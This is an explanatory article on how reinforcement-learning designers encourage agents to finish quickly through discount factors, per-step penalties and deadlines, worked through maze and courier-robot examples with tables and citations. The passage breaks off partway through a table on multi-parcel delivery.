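# Discounted reward, per-step penalties and rewarding agents for finishing quickly

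## Three ways to tell an agent to finish soon

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that has earned the highest total. Robots have learned to reach for objects this way, and language models have learned to work through a mathematics problem before answering it. In most such jobs, the people who set the task also want it done quickly. A robot arm that takes four minutes to pick up a cup is not much use, and a language model that writes thirty pages to add two fractions wastes money. Training responds only to the reward, so those people have to build the preference for speed into the reward or into the rules that decide when an attempt ends.

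### States, actions, episodes, returns

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which is everything about its situation that affects what can happen next, and it picks an *action*. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then produces a new state and a *reward*, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. The same action in the same state may lead to different states, with fixed probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. For a robot in a maze, the state is the square it stands on, and the actions are moves to the neighbouring squares.

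A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action based on its situation, and it is what training changes. The rule may name a single action (at this junction, turn left) or give odds (left seven times in ten).

An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It ends at *termination*, for example when the robot gets out of the maze or its battery dies. The agent receives no reward, positive or negative, after termination, and the next attempt starts afresh. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, in the simplest case R₁ + R₂ + R₃ and so on up to the last step. The same policy can produce different returns by chance, so training looks for the policy with the highest average return.

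### A maze robot with no reason to hurry

A standard textbook exercise shows what can happen when the reward does not depend on speed. A robot in a maze receives a reward of +1 for escaping and zero at all other times. Each run is an episode, and the robot learns to maximise its total reward, without discounting. The student has to explain why, after much training, the robot is no better at escaping than it was at the start.

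The robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 for every other step, so a run that escapes in 12 steps earns a total of 1, and so does a run of 40,000. In a finite maze whose every square connects to the exit, a robot that moves at random will eventually get out with probability 1. Random wandering therefore already has an average return of 1, and no policy can do better. The learning algorithm may be working perfectly, but there is nothing left for it to improve. A larger reward doesn't help, because if escaping is worth 100, every run that gets out earns 100.

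Engineers seldom let a robot wander for 40,000 steps. They stop the run and start another, and this cut-off creates some pressure towards speed even if nobody intended it. It is better to add the pressure deliberately, usually in one of three ways.

### Discount, penalty, deadline

Let T be the number of steps an episode takes and B the goal bonus, the reward paid once on reaching the goal.

With *discounting*, a reward shrinks with every step of delay. The designer picks a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and a reward that comes T steps from the start is multiplied by γ^T. An episode that reaches the goal at step T therefore has a return of γ^T × B, where B is the goal bonus. (Many textbooks treat the first reward as undelayed and write γ^(T−1). For a goal bonus, this divides every return by the same γ, so the ranking of policies stays the same.) *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*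 (2024) uses this scheme, with a reward of 1 on entering the goal and 0 otherwise, for tasks where the agent should arrive in as few steps as possible. To simplify the analysis, it also assumes that the environment and the policy are deterministic. The number of steps can then be calculated from the return. At γ = 0.95, a return of 0.54 means that the agent arrived after 12 steps, since 0.95^12 ≈ 0.54.

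A *step penalty* subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward at every step. An episode of T steps has a return of B − cT if it reaches the goal, where B is the bonus for success, and −cT if it ends anywhere else. If the designer drops the bonus and sets c to 1, the return is −T, so the best policy is the one with the shortest average episode, provided that episodes end only at the goal. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, call this a minimum-time task when there is no discounting. They consider it a simpler specification than a discounted reward for success, because the designer does not have to make γ part of the problem. Mountain Car, a classic exercise in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, also gives a reward of −1 per step.

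*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats tasks with the same non-zero reward on every step as one family. If that reward is negative, the agent's goal is to terminate after as few steps as possible. If it is positive, the goal is to last as long as possible, which suits balancing a pole on a moving cart but is the opposite of what we want in the maze. The constant has these effects because termination stops the per-step reward. In a discounted task that never ends, subtracting c from every reward lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

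A *deadline* gives the bonus only if the agent arrives within some number of steps H, so the return is B if T is at most H and 0 otherwise. Early and late arrivals within the limit are worth the same. The state has to include the time remaining, because the best action can depend on it. With two steps left, a robot may have to take a risky route that it would sensibly avoid with fifty left.

Here is the reward under each formula for two of the maze runs, with B = 1, γ = 0.95, c = 0.01 and H = 30.

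| Reward | Goal reached after T steps | Ended after T steps without the goal | 12-step escape | 40-step escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal bonus only | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount | γ^T × B | 0 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Step penalty | B − cT | −cT | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Deadline | B if T ≤ H, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three remedies now rank the quick escape first, but this is an easy case, and they disagree on some others. Designers can also combine them, and often do without much thought, because most learning algorithms already include γ.

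A deadline can be part of the task or merely a convenience of training. Vasan and colleagues object that popular collections of test tasks, including OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, build fixed time limits into the tasks. They would rather treat the limit as a setting that the learning system may tune. In their version of a task where a simulated two-joint arm reaches for a target, running out of time does not end the episode. The arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it was, and the penalties keep adding up, including one for the time a reset would take on a real robot. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the limit is 100 steps and a reset adds a penalty of 20. An agent that times out three times and then reaches the target in 25 steps has a return of −385, which is −120 for each failed attempt and −25 for the last one. Vasan and colleagues conclude that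 one can change the limit safely without altering the problem. That seems slightly overstated, since the number of resets depends on the limit and each reset lowers the return. But their method does stop the agent from avoiding the penalty for a slow attempt by letting time run out.

### What counts as a step

These formulas measure time in steps, not seconds. A step is one round of choosing an action and seeing the result, and the designer decides how long it lasts. According to Vasan and colleagues, robot controllers commonly choose an action between 10 and 125 times a second. A penalty of 0.01 per step therefore adds up to 0.1 per second at the lowest rate and 1.25 per second at the highest. Copying c or γ to a robot with a different control rate changes the task.

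With a language model, the designer has more choice about what counts as a step. A step can be a token (a word or part of a word), a tool call, such as running code or searching the web, or a turn, meaning one whole message in a conversation. The choice affects what the model is pushed to do less of. Ten pages of reasoning followed by a single web search count as thousands of steps if the designer counts tokens, but as one step if the designer counts tool calls.

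### Where discounting came from

Discounting is the only one of the three remedies with a long published history, which begins in economics. Nineteenth-century economists explained people's preference for the present by many motives. John Rae wrote in 1834 that the uncertainty of life and the pull of pleasures within reach strengthen this preference, while self-restraint and the wish to leave something to one's heirs weaken it. In 1937 Paul Samuelson replaced these motives with a single number. In the notation economists now use, well-being k periods from now counts (1/(1+ρ))^k times as much as well-being today, where ρ (rho) is the discount rate. The discount factor γ in reinforcement learning is equal to 1/(1+ρ), so a rate of 5% a period corresponds to a γ of about 0.95.

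Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximises such a sum. Choice over time was not even his main subject, as Fievet (2021) points out in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. Samuelson wanted to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from income, by watching how someone spreads spending over time. He made the discount rate constant "for simplicity". Economists still adopted the formula almost at once. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its likeness to compound interest. Evidence that people choose this way played little part, and when researchers tested the model's assumptions, virtually every one failed in at least some situations.

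That record is damaging if the formula is meant to describe people. It matters less to a designer, who includes γ in an agent's instructions and judges it by whether those instructions produce the behaviour they want.

The formula came to machine learning through the mathematics of planning. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a theory of how to make a series of decisions about a changing system. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, calls these problems "multi-stage decision processes", and by 1957 he had worked out the version that includes chance, the Markov decision process. Ronald Howard's 1960 book gave a practical method of solution called policy iteration, which works out how good the current policy is from every state, switches to better actions wherever there are any, and repeats until nothing changes. Bellman had published a similar idea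 in 1957. Howard (2002) recalls that he was already writing his thesis that year and did not know of Bellman's idea, though his adviser may have.

David Blackwell took up the same problem in 1962, describing someone who looks at a system once a day, chooses an action and receives an income. A unit of income n days away is worth βⁿ, with β below 1. Blackwell noted that the case β = 1 is substantially harder. One reason is that if the process never ends, an undiscounted total can grow without limit, and two policies that both earn an infinite amount are hard to rank. A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite. Reinforcement learning adopted the formula and kept this convenience, so a discount factor γ of 0.99 doesn't prove that anyone wanted the agent to finish quickly.

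### A courier with four options

The maze has only one kind of success and no way to fail, so it is too easy a test of a reward function. A small delivery problem is harder but can still be solved by hand. A courier robot starts at a depot with one parcel. It must choose one of four options and cannot switch partway.

| Option | Steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Steady route | 10 | The robot always arrives |
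| Uneven route | 2 or 20, equally likely | The robot always arrives |
| Risky shortcut | 3 | The robot arrives with probability 0.8; otherwise it breaks down and the episode ends |
| Exit | 1 | The episode is over and the parcel undelivered |

The steady route follows the pavement. The uneven route leads through a gate that is open half the time. The trip takes 2 steps if the gate is open and 20 if it is shut, because the robot then has to go round. The robot cannot tell from the depot whether the gate will be open. The shortcut goes down a flight of stairs. Any fall happens on the third step, so the attempt lasts 3 steps whether or not the parcel arrives. To take the exit, the robot just ends its shift at the door.

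Delivery earns the goal bonus B. Unless the designer decides otherwise, a breakdown or an exit brings no reward or penalty of its own. The success probability, the chance that the episode ends at the goal, is 1 for the steady and uneven routes, 0.8 for the shortcut and 0 for the exit.

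## Reading a discount factor: how much near and distant rewards count

The courier's steady route takes 10 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery by that route is worth 0.35 of the goal bonus when the robot sets out. With 0.99 it is worth 0.90, and with 0.999 it is worth 0.99. The gaps become much larger over longer delays.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
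|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 0.90 |

The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯. It equals the discounted return of an agent that earns a reward of 1 on every step forever. The *half-life*, ln(0.5)/ln(γ) steps, is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight.

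Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, though the word "horizon" suggests otherwise. A reward one effective horizon away keeps about 37% of its value (35% at γ = 0.9), and all the steps after that point together carry the same share of the total weight. The weight falls below 1% only after about five effective horizons. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the term differently, mainly for undiscounted tasks of fixed length, as a measure of how much experience an algorithm needs to find a good policy.

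When γ is close to 1, the third decimal place matters. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, endless reward by over 10%.

The effect of γ on a choice depends on how far apart the rewards are in time. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, describe an agent that can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a later reward of 2. If the rewards fall on the first and the fifth step, the agent should go right once γ exceeds about 0.84, because 0.84^4 is roughly one half. Raising γ can also change the best choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a fork where the left branch is best for very small and very large γ, and the right branch is best in between.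 For example, suppose left gives a reward of 1 at once and 10 after 20 steps, while right gives 4 after 5 steps. Left is better at γ = 0.5, right at 0.85, and left again at 0.95.

### Converting γ when the step changes

Because these figures count steps, the same γ can correspond to very different lengths of time. A robot that chooses 10 actions a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 10 seconds. At 125 actions a second, the same γ gives an effective horizon of 0.8 seconds, and the robot will ignore most of what its movements lead to.

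The remedy is to fix the discount per second and work out γ from it. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) gives the continuous version, in which a cost that lies τ units of time ahead has the weight e^(−βτ). The discount rate β corresponds to γ = e^(−β) for a step of one unit, and therefore to e^(−βΔ) for a step of length Δ. Two rules follow:

- If the designer halves the step, the new γ is the square root of the old one, so 0.99 becomes 0.995.
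- If the agent holds each action for k of the old steps, the new γ is the old one to the power k. With k = 4, 0.99 becomes 0.961.

When the robot goes from 10 to 125 actions a second, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99^(10/125), or about 0.9992, restores the 10-second horizon.

The mistake can be very large with language models. If γ = 0.99 applies per message, a reward that arrives after five messages keeps 95% of its value, but if it applies per token, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token answer keeps only 0.004%.

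### Discounting as a chance of survival

The discounted return can be derived without assuming any impatience. Suppose all rewards count in full, but after every step the episode stops with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does. The episode is still running after t steps with probability γ^t, so a reward r due then adds γ^t × r to the average return. The sum over all steps is the discounted return. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention this as a philosophical justification for the usual formula, in which the agent may die at any step and does not care what comes afterwards.

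Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) give the same argument in continuous time in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. If an agent faces a constant hazard rate λ (the risk of dying per unit of time), it survives until time t with probability e^(−λt), which equals γ^t when γ = e^(−λ). They show that discounting by γ with no hazard and facing the hazard with no discounting give equal values for every policy, state and action, so no experiment on behaviour could distinguish the two.

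In this interpretation, the table's effective horizon is the average number of steps before an episode stops, and the half-life is the number of steps by which half of all episodes have stopped. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 behaves as if each step carried a 1% risk of losing all future reward.

This reading works only if the risk is the same for every action, so γ cannot represent the courier's stairs, where only one of the four options carries a 20% chance of a fall. A designer can also count a risk twice. If the simulator already stops 1% of runs at each step and the designer sets γ to 0.99 to account for those stops, the agent learns to act as if the risk were about 2%.

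Real episodes rarely stop at a constant rate. In *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023) consider episodes such as website visits, whose lengths vary but follow a known distribution. The agent collects the reward at step h only if the visit lasts at least h steps, so the correct weight for that reward is P(H ≥ h), the probability that the visit's length H is at least h. If visits are equally likely to last any number of steps from 1 to 10, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, and then zero. If the chance of stopping is the same at every step, the weights are the familiar powers of γ.

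Here too, the length must depend only on chance. Mandal and colleagues contrast their setting with tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. In those tasks, each policy produces its own distribution of lengths, so the equivalence fails. A designer therefore can't record how long a delivery robot's trips take and use the resulting curve as a discount, because the curve would change as soon as the robot learned a faster route.

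### Why constant discounting never reverses a plan

A constant γ also keeps plans consistent over time, a property economists discovered before reinforcement learning existed. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan today will still follow it later if everything turns out as expected. He found that they usually won't. If the weight of a future pleasure depends only on how far away it is, the person keeps to the plan in all circumstances only if that weight shrinks by a constant percentage per unit of time. Strotz explained that, with a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 looks the same in 1957 as it did in 1956.

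People and animals seem to discount along a *hyperbolic* curve, which Fedus and colleagues report fits many experiments on humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons better than a constant discount factor does. The curve gives a reward after a delay t a weight of 1/(1+kt), for some positive k, so it falls steeply at first and then flattens. Lattimore and Hutter give the standard example. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they prefer $100 at once to $110 the next day. The formula reproduces this switch with k = 0.2 per day.

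| Discounting | Seen 30 days ahead: $100 or $110 a day later | Seen on the day: $100 or $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 14.3 or **15.3** | **100** or 91.7 |
| Constant, γ = 0.9 | **4.24** or 4.20 | **100** or 99 |

Under constant discounting, the second amount is always worth 0.99 times as much as the first, however far away both are. A more patient person with γ = 0.95 would choose the $110 on both occasions. New information, such as a blocked road, can still change what the agent does, but the passing of time alone cannot.

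Strotz saw two sensible responses for people who know they will change their minds. They can bind themselves in advance, like Odysseus at the mast, or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow.

An agent that does neither can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that always looks only two steps ahead. It can leave a corridor for a single reward, which is 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third, and so on. On the first step it plans to leave on the second, for 2/3. On the second step it can see the 3/4 reward, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and never earns anything. An agent with γ = 0.9 leaves on the third step, when the discounted reward is highest. Lattimore and Hutter add that many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth without serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

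They also prove a more general result than Strotz's, for agents whose weights may change with age. Such an agent is consistent if and only if the weights it uses later are a constant multiple of the original weights for the same dates. An agent with a fixed deadline is therefore consistent, but one whose deadline moves back by one step at every step is not, and the two-step view in the corridor amounts to such a moving deadline.

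Hyperbolic weights can still be reasonable. Suppose a robot works in one of two districts, equally likely, and doesn't know which. In the rough district it survives each step with probability 0.9, and in the quiet one with probability 0.99. Its chance of surviving the first step is 0.945. If it is still running after 50 steps, it is almost certainly in the quiet district, and its chance of surviving the next step is about 0.989. The risk per step therefore falls with time even though neither district gets safer. Fedus and colleagues build on a 1998 result by Sozou, who showed that if the unknown hazard rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1+kt).

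This robot need not go back on its plans. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) explains that the chance of surviving until a later time, given survival so far, is the original curve's value at that later time divided by its value now. Dividing by the same constant doesn't change the ranking of future rewards, which is what Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires. The reversal in the table happens because the person restarts the curve each day, ignoring what 30 safe days have shown about the risk. To stay consistent, the agent needs a clock, because its best action depends on the time elapsed as well as on the state.

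The practical gains from hyperbolic discounting have been modest. Fedus and colleagues tested it in a small environment where the agent chooses once among several paths, and longer paths give larger rewards. Each episode has its own hidden risk of death per step. The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, while agents with a single γ had errors of 0.566 or more. But the agent with γ = 0.975 still picked the right path. When the risks came from a uniform distribution instead of an exponential one, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for γ = 0.975. On 19 Atari games, their method beat a strong baseline in 14. A second version, which learned values for the same range of horizons but acted on an ordinary γ, did about as well, so the hyperbolic weights did not cause the improvement. Work on the general theory continues. *Decoupling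 Time and Risk* (2026), for instance, combines general discount functions with sensitivity to risk.

### Part of the goal, or an aid to learning

So far γ has described what the designer wants. Very often, the same symbol instead stands for a discount factor chosen to make learning easier.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish two discount factors. The *evaluation* discount factor belongs to the task and determines how good a policy is. The planning algorithm uses the *guidance* discount factor, which may be lower. They generated 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and 2 actions each, and fixed the evaluation factor at 0.99. The planner had to estimate how each task worked from between 5 and 50 short runs. With little data, planning with a guidance factor below 0.99 produced policies that scored better at the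 evaluation factor of 0.99 than planning with 0.99 itself. The best guidance factor rose as the data increased. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports the same pattern.

The explanation is overfitting: the planner picks a policy that fits accidents in its data. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so (barring ties) only one policy can be optimal, regardless of how actions move the agent between states. As γ rises, the number of policies that could be optimal grows. With 10 states and 2 actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 policies. A planner that uses five runs to choose among hundreds of policies can easily choose one that merely looks good in those runs.

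Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound on the loss, with one part that shrinks as the guidance factor rises and another that grows. The bound explains the pattern but is far too loose for choosing a guidance factor. For a guidance factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the first part alone is 90, when no policy can have a return above 100. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) supports the idea that shorter horizons can help, especially when the agent cannot see the whole state.

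A learning algorithm can fail when γ is high. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports a task of limited length where the aim was to maximise the undiscounted total, but the algorithm failed once γ went above 0.99. The paper's solution was to keep γ at 0.99 or below and learn a modified reward that made up for the short horizon. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400.

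A γ chosen to help learning can also change which policy the agent learns. If the designer of the left-or-right choice values the later reward of 2 in full but lowers γ to 0.8 to stabilise training, the trained agent will go left. The designer can detect this by scoring the trained policy with the evaluation discount factor, which may well be 1.

### The dispute over a constant γ

Even when γ is meant to be part of the goal, researchers disagree about whether using the same value at every step can express what people reasonably want.

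Naik and colleagues argue against discounting for work that never ends, such as routing internet traffic or cooling a data centre. The usual definition calls a policy optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. With a small table of states, such a policy always exists. But a neural network cannot represent every policy, and among those it can represent, one will usually be better in some states and another in others. Choosing between them requires deciding how much each state matters. Weighting the starting state most heavily makes little sense if the agent will never return to it. The natural choice is to weight states by how often the agent visits them, but then γ does not affect the ranking of policies. If the average reward per step is r, every future step is worth r on average, so the discounted value is r/(1−γ). The designer might as well maximise the average reward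 directly.

This seems right, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Naik and colleagues do not object to episodic tasks, such as the maze and the courier, where the total reward of an episode gives each policy a score.

Discounting can also cause trouble in tasks with a goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent on a line of six squares with the goal at the far end. The five moves to the goal carry penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while staying at the near end carries a penalty of 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the total penalty is infinite for staying and 15 for going. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 for staying and 11.4 for going, so the optimal agent never sets out, even though discounting was supposed to hurry it along. At γ = 0.95, the totals are 20 and 13.1, and the agent goes.

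Pitis raises a different objection, that a constant γ limits which preferences can be represented. In his example, someone walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths and can jump down to a lower path but not climb back up. He assigns a value of 50 to staying on the high path, 0 to the middle one and 100 to the low one, as well as values to several routes that switch paths. No constant γ below 1 can reproduce all of these values with three states. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the other routes give the high path a value of −30 and the middle one −20, which reverses their order.

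Pitis lists seven axioms for rational planning and argues that those values are reasonable because the cliff walker satisfies them. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The others require, roughly, that the agent ignores actions it could never take, that its plans stay consistent over time, and that the very distant future matters less and less. The axioms imply a discount factor that may depend on the state and the action, and may even exceed 1 for some steps, as long as rewards are still discounted in the long run.

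He also proves a result that makes his example much less of a problem. For any preferences that satisfy the axioms and have an optimal policy, and for any constant γ below 1, there is a reward function that makes the same policy optimal and gives it the right value. Only the suboptimal policies are ranked incorrectly. This still matters because agents don't always find the optimal policy, and one that falls short may choose a worse policy over a better one. The designer would also need to know the value of optimal behaviour to write this reward function, and someone who knew that would have little need to train the agent.

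*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for a reward and a discount factor to express it. The paper adds one axiom to the four standard ones. When the same experience is put in front of any two futures, the strength of the preference between them must shrink to some fraction γ, between 0 and 1, which may depend on the added experience but not on the two futures. A goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if some reward function, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, expresses it. *AdaGamma* (2026) is an attempt to let γ vary with the state in practice.

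Some ordinary goals fail the test, so no choice of reward and γ can express them. Suppose the courier's owner wants as few steps as possible, provided that at least 90% of parcels arrive. The shortcut doesn't meet this condition, so the owner prefers the steady route. But choosing between the two by coin toss delivers exactly 90% of parcels in 6.5 steps on average, and the owner prefers that to the steady route's 10. This preference violates the axiom of independence, under which mixing the steady route into both sides of a comparison should not change which side is preferred. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate the axiom.

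For goals that pass, γ is constant only if every step shrinks the strength of preference by the same fraction. Before choosing a formula, the designer can compare a ten-step delay to a parcel worth 100 with the same delay to a parcel worth 10. If the first delay is ten times as bad as the second, a constant γ below 1 describes the goal. If both are equally bad, γ should be 1, and a step penalty should be used to encourage speed.

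## Comparing the two when durations are certain

The courier's steady route always takes 10 steps. If every route has a fixed length like this and leads to the same reward, a discount factor and a step penalty give the same best policy, because both favor the shortest route. If the routes lead to rewards of different sizes, the two methods can favor different routes, even when nothing in the task depends on chance.

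### The identity

Suppose an agent pays a penalty of 1 at the start of every step until it reaches the goal, and the designer discounts these penalties by γ. The first penalty counts in full, the second counts γ, and the last, at the start of step T, counts γ^(T−1). Call the total S:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + ⋯ + γ^(T−1)

Multiplying both sides by γ gives

γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + ⋯ + γ^T

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S − γS = 1 − γ^T. The agent's return is therefore

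−S = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = −1/(1 − γ) + γ^T/(1 − γ)

For a given γ, the first term on the right is constant and the second is γ^T times a positive number. An agent that receives no penalties and a discounted bonus of 1 on arrival has a return of γ^T. The discounted penalty is therefore an increasing linear function of the discounted bonus, so both give the same ranking of all routes. At γ = 0.9, the discounted penalty is −10 + 10γ^T.

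| Steps to the goal | Discounted bonus of 1 (γ = 0.9) | Discounted penalty of 1 per step (γ = 0.9) | Undiscounted penalty of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | −1.90 | −2 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −6.51 | −10 |
| 20 | 0.12 | −8.78 | −20 |

The discounted bonus and the discounted penalty still rank routes the same way when the number of steps depends on chance, because the penalty is a straight-line function of the bonus and their averages follow the same line. The courier's uneven route takes 2 or 20 steps with equal probability. Its average discounted bonus is 0.466 and its average discounted penalty is −5.34, which is −10 + 10 × 0.466. Both formulas put it ahead of the steady route. The undiscounted penalty is not a straight-line function of γ^T, so it may rank routes differently when the number of steps depends on chance.

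The proof requires that the penalties stop only at the goal. It still covers an agent that wanders forever, because a bonus of 0 and a penalty of −10 is also a point on the line. A breakdown on the stairs violates the requirement because it ends the penalties after 3 steps without a delivery.

The identity is a special case of *potential shaping*, a standard way to change rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer assigns each state a number, called its potential, then adds γ times the next state's potential, minus the current state's potential, to each step's reward. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential is 0 at the goal and 10 everywhere else. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to an ordinary step and −10 to the step into the goal. A bonus of 10 on arrival is worth 9 when that last step begins, so the last step also comes to −1, and the goal bonus with shaping is exactly equivalent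 to a penalty of 1 per step.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that potential shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, here −10, so it cannot change their order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists every reward change that keeps the order of all policies for a fixed γ. Besides shaping, the only other such changes are multiplying all rewards by a positive number and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Removing the discount changes γ itself, so this result doesn't cover it and its effect needs a separate argument.

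### Turning values back into distances

Solving the identity for T gives an agent's distance from the goal in terms of its expected return V. The distance is log_γ(V) steps under a discounted bonus of 1, and log_γ(1 + (1−γ)V) steps under a discounted penalty of 1 per step. With γ = 0.9, an expected return of −6.51 under the penalty corresponds to 10 steps.

Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025) give both conversions in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Most of the agents in their experiments had learned from a step penalty, so for those they used the second. These agents could manage short trips but got lost on long ones. The method converts a trained agent's estimates of V into distances between states sampled from recorded data. It then finds the shortest path through those states and gives the agent one waypoint at a time, with no further training. This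 raised one agent's success rate from 1.4% to 78.6% in a giant maze, where a simulated walking robot had to piece together a route because the recorded trips were all short.

Converting a return into a number of steps is less accurate far from the goal. At γ = 0.9, the returns for 50 and 60 steps are −9.95 and −9.98, so a tiny error in the estimated return becomes an error of many steps. Opryshko and colleagues steer the search towards chains of short hops, where the estimates are more reliable.

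Short distances can also help an agent learn long ones. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) points out that, in a task without chance, learning the best discounted value is equivalent to learning the length of the shortest path. Lengths add along a path, so values multiply. If a waypoint is 4 steps away and the goal is 6 steps beyond it, the value of the whole trip is 0.9⁴ × 0.9⁶ = 0.9¹⁰. Several earlier methods build values for long trips this way.

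### Dropping the discount

When T is certain and there is one goal, discounted reward and an undiscounted per-step penalty favor the same policy. Both γ^T and −T fall as T rises, and any formula that falls as T rises ranks the shortest route first. As long as the agent has to make the trip, the best policy is the same for any γ between 0 and 1 and any positive penalty c.

Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, prove a broader version for tasks without chance. The shortest path is optimal for every such γ and for every deadline, and it remains optimal if the goal stays in place and the agent earns the reward again on each visit. (If the deadline is too tight for any route, the shortest path is merely tied with all the others at zero.)

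Both formulas rank the routes in the same order, but they differ in how much a delay reduces the return. With an undiscounted penalty, the 11th step reduces it by the same amount as the 101st. With a discounted bonus at γ = 0.9, the 11th step reduces it by 0.035 of the bonus and the 101st by less than 0.000003. This difference doesn't matter when the agent is only comparing routes to one goal, but it does when the agent has to weigh time against something else.

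### Two rewards of different size

Suppose the courier can collect a reward of 1 after 5 steps or a reward of 2 after 15 steps, but not both. A discounting agent compares γ⁵ with 2γ¹⁵, and waits for the larger reward if γ is above about 0.933, where γ¹⁰ exceeds one half. An undiscounted agent with a penalty of c per step compares 1 − 5c with 2 − 15c, and waits if c is below 0.1. If c is 0.05, the agent with the step penalty waits, and the discounting agent makes the same choice if γ is 0.95 but takes the smaller reward if γ is 0.9.

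No fixed pairing of γ and c keeps them in agreement, because the two thresholds respond to different changes in the task.

| Choice | Discounting agent waits if | Penalised agent waits if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 after 5 steps, or 2 after 15 | γ > 0.933 | c < 0.1 |
| Both rewards doubled: 2 or 4 | γ > 0.933 | c < 0.2 |
| Both rewards raised by 1: 2 or 3 | γ > 0.960 | c < 0.1 |
| Both rewards 100 steps further away | γ > 0.933 | c < 0.1 |

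The agent's choice depends on the ratio of the rewards under discounting and on their difference under a step penalty. If the designer rescales all the rewards, c must change by the same factor, but γ can stay the same. According to an approximation by Modirshanechi and colleagues, a discounted bonus of 1 loses about 1−γ per step when γ is close to 1 and the trip is short compared with the effective horizon. A bonus of B therefore loses about (1−γ)B per step, as if the step penalty were proportional to the bonus. Discounting suits a courier carrying ice, because the ice loses a fraction of its value every minute. A fixed penalty better describes the cost of the robot's electricity, which is the same whatever is in the parcel.

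Designers who use both at once may get a surprise. With discounted penalties of c per step and a discounted bonus of B, the identity gives a return of

(B + c/(1−γ)) × γ^T − c/(1−γ)

The last term is the same for every route, so the penalty has the same effect as adding c/(1−γ) to every bonus and discounting as before. With γ = 0.95 and c = 0.05, this adds 1 to each, so the courier chooses as if the rewards were 2 and 3. As the table shows, it would then wait only if γ were above 0.960, so it takes the nearer reward. It would have waited with either this discount or this penalty alone.

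### Several parcels on one trip

The formulas can also rank plans differently when all the rewards are equal, if the agent collects more than one of them. Suppose the courier has four parcels. One is for a house 4 steps to the left, and the others are for houses 5, 6 and 7 steps to the right.

| Order | Arrival times | Length of the whole trip | Sum of arrival times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left first | 4, 13, 14, 15 | 15 | 46 |
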